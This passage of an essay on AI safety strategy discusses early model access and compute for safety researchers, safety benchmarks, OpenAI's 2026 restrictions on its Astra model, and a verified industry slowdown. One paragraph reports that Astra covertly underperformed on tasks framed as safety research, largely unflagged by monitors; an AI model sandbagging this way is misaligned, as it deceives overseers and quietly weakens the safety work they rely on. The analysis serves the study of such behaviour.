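A company could improve the ratio by giving its safety researchers better tools than its capabilities researchers have. Wehner suggests using each new model only for safety research for the first month.

The gain from one such month would be modest. Suppose a new model doubles the pace of both kinds of research for a year, but capabilities researchers get it a month late. Safety research then produces 1.6 units and capabilities research produces 1.92, so the ratio of safety to capabilities is 0.83 instead of 0.8. Even if the model made research ten times as fast, the ratio would reach only 0.86. A longer wait would help more but would also cost the company more. Safety researchers would need to have their experiments ready on the first day, and they would be using the model when the company knew least about how it behaves.

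Anthropic has delayed wider access to a model before, to give outside defenders a head start on attackers. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In between, it offered them to a limited set of partners, who used them to secure their software. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. The delay didn't give safety researchers a head start on capabilities researchers, because Anthropic's own research teams were using Mythos Preview by March.

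Early access is also less useful to safety researchers if the model does worse work for them. OpenAI found signs of this in GPT-6 Astra, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. On otherwise matched coding tasks, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when OpenAI described the task as safety research and about 16% when it described it as capabilities research. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence of a deliberate strategy, and that the model may have treated the safety tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing them openly. The test compares two descriptions of similar work, so it doesn't show how much real safety teams gain from Astra. But monitors mostly failed to flag the behaviour, so a safety team could lose part of its speed gain without noticing.

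Reserving compute for safety could have a larger effect. Suppose capabilities research has doubled in pace and safety research has sped up only 1.5 times, so that the ratio has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. Safety research would have to go another third faster to restore the ratio. That would take about 2.8 times as much compute, according to the illustrative formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

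If safety started with 5% of a company's compute, its share would have to rise to about 14%. The capabilities share would fall from 95% to 86%, which would slow capabilities research by only about 4%, using the exponent of 0.45 from Greenblatt's formula. When safety's share is small, moving compute to it therefore slows capabilities research only slightly. This makes it hard to argue that a company can't spare more compute for safety, though a company in a close race may still be reluctant to accept a 4% slowdown.

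The main objection is that safety researchers might not be able to use the extra compute well. If they lack good questions, or people to check results, more agents would produce experiments that go unread. A compute pledge would also have to grow with the company, unlike OpenAI's 2023 pledge, and outsiders would have to check whether the company kept it.

### Benchmarks and tools for safety research

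People outside the leading companies can't reserve those companies' compute, but they can make safety research easier to automate. Wehner thinks this is more practical than slowing down capabilities research, because nobody has to agree to it first.

Because clear feedback matters so much in his forecast, he recommends turning more safety problems into tasks with a score. Researchers could train models to misbehave in known ways, so others can test whether a method finds or fixes the fault. They could also build simulated workplaces where one team's AI tries to cause harm and another team tries to stop it. Anthropic's work on ten alignment failures is evidence that this can help a great deal, since agents made quick progress once people had chosen the benchmarks.

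Wehner also suggests writing detailed research proposals, so that people can supply the new ideas and leave the engineering to agents. Safety researchers could also publish their notes and failed experiments, because AI systems have less material to learn from in safety than in capabilities research. His top recommendation is that safety researchers start automating their own work now and fix what breaks, so that they can plug in better models as these arrive.

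These tools could also speed up capabilities research. Software that lets agents plan, run and analyse safety experiments would work for almost any other experiment, and companies are likely to build their own version. A library of models with known hidden faults is much less useful for making AI more capable. The library is the better choice by the simple model's test for individual projects, even if the general software would save safety researchers more time. Wehner acknowledges a significant risk of speeding up capabilities, but he expects automation tools built by safety researchers to strongly favour safety on balance.

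Benchmarks could also draw effort away from problems that nobody can measure yet. If those are the problems that matter at Cotton-Barratt's peak, a higher measured pace of safety research would be falsely reassuring.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted its own research

Capabilities research can also slow down, and OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 are the best-documented example. From July 20, when part of its training system was shut down, until August 6, most of the computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements.

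On August 7, OpenAI said it had paused parts of Astra's development after tests showed significant progress in agentic coding and cybersecurity (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). In the following week, about 85% of the chips this freed went to other models.

OpenAI's figures show that Astra's chips for this work fell by 59.2%, while those of other models rose by 17.2%, a gain equal to 85% of Astra's loss. The other models must therefore have started with about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra (0.85 × 59.2 ÷ 17.2). So Astra's share of the chips fell from about 25% to 11%, while the total fell by only about 2%.

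The restrictions moved work on OpenAI's riskiest model into safer surroundings, as the company intended. They were not meant to slow down research in general. Researchers presumably preferred to use Astra, so their work on other models may have been less valuable to them. In that case, 85% overstates how much research the company kept going. OpenAI doesn't report what the extra experiments were for, and some may have been safety research.

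The July restrictions had more effect because they covered the training system itself, so staff had fewer places to move their work. On August 18, OpenAI went further and said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to a later issue of *X-Risk Weekly*. The delay to Astra was still short, and OpenAI had shipped the model by the time The Next Web published *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* in September.

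A company that wants its restrictions to help safety research catch up has to decide how to use the compute they free. In August, the Astra rules freed about 15% of the chips in the work OpenAI analysed. Assigning those chips to safety research would have sped up that research while the rules slowed capabilities work. OpenAI says that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how best to use compute affected by new controls.

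### A verified slowdown

Slowing capabilities research across all the leading companies would improve the ratio and leave more time for laws and institutions. In the simple model, suppose capabilities research has become twice as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast. If capabilities research returned to its old pace and safety research kept its gain, the ratio would rise from 0.6 to 1.2.

Leaders of the two companies that have published most about how AI speeds up their own research now support some kind of slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September that companies may need to slow down when they can no longer confidently show that their systems are safe, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026). He expects the pace of progress to depend more on confidence in monitoring than on capability. He also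 wants governments to turn the companies' voluntary safety policies into requirements that outside auditors or public bodies enforce.

On September 12, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed. Anthropic was speeding up at the time, and METR was measuring the speed-up.

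The usual argument against one company pausing alone is that a less careful company would take the lead. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead and has done 0.8 units of safety research per unit of capability, while its closest rival has done 0.4. If the leader pauses for a year, the rival passes it and reaches dangerous capabilities first, with half as much safety research. If the leader pauses for less than six months, it stays ahead, but its lead helps safety only if it is willing to use that time for safety research.

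Critics doubt that AI companies will put safety ahead of sales. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York politician, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Another critic, Nathan Calvin, noted that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin and defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, and he cites several costly decisions, including the delay to Mythos, as evidence that it puts safety ahead of sales. Those decisions mostly delayed or restricted what customers could use, which a company in a race can do more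 easily than it can slow its research.

A joint slowdown would keep any one company from falling behind, but each would need proof that the others had slowed down too. Anthropic thinks a joint slowdown would require well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Developers would be tempted to cheat because whoever secretly continued could take the lead, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Countries have built systems to verify arms agreements, but those took decades.

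AI-assisted research makes verification harder still. Inspectors might be able to detect a very large training run from its use of chips and electricity, but they would find it harder to tell whether thousands of agents on ordinary servers were testing safety methods or looking for more efficient ways to train the next model. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that researchers would quickly find other uses for any compute the agreement didn't cover.

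Reviewers inside the companies could help with this, since they can see what the agents are working on. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees'. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave some areas unchecked. As agents produce more work per employee, the number of reviewers would have to grow too, or they would have to rely on AI systems they can't fully check.

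Forethought's article proposes a narrower restriction, in which an international project would control only large training runs meant to produce AI that can automate AI research, chip design or the development of catastrophic technologies. Other companies could still build and sell other advanced AI, which would make the rule more acceptable to industry and reduce the reward for breaking it. Few companies can afford such large runs, so inspectors could watch each one closely.

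It is hard to decide which models the rule covers. A reader of the article asked how anyone could clearly define AI that meaningfully automates AI research, and a model that is very good at ordinary programming already does much of that work. Forethought compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which courts can enforce without a complete list of offences. It also acknowledges that someone might buy a permitted model and train it further until it could do what the rule forbids. A strict version of the rule would slow safety research as well as capabilities research, unless the project gave safety teams access to the restricted models.
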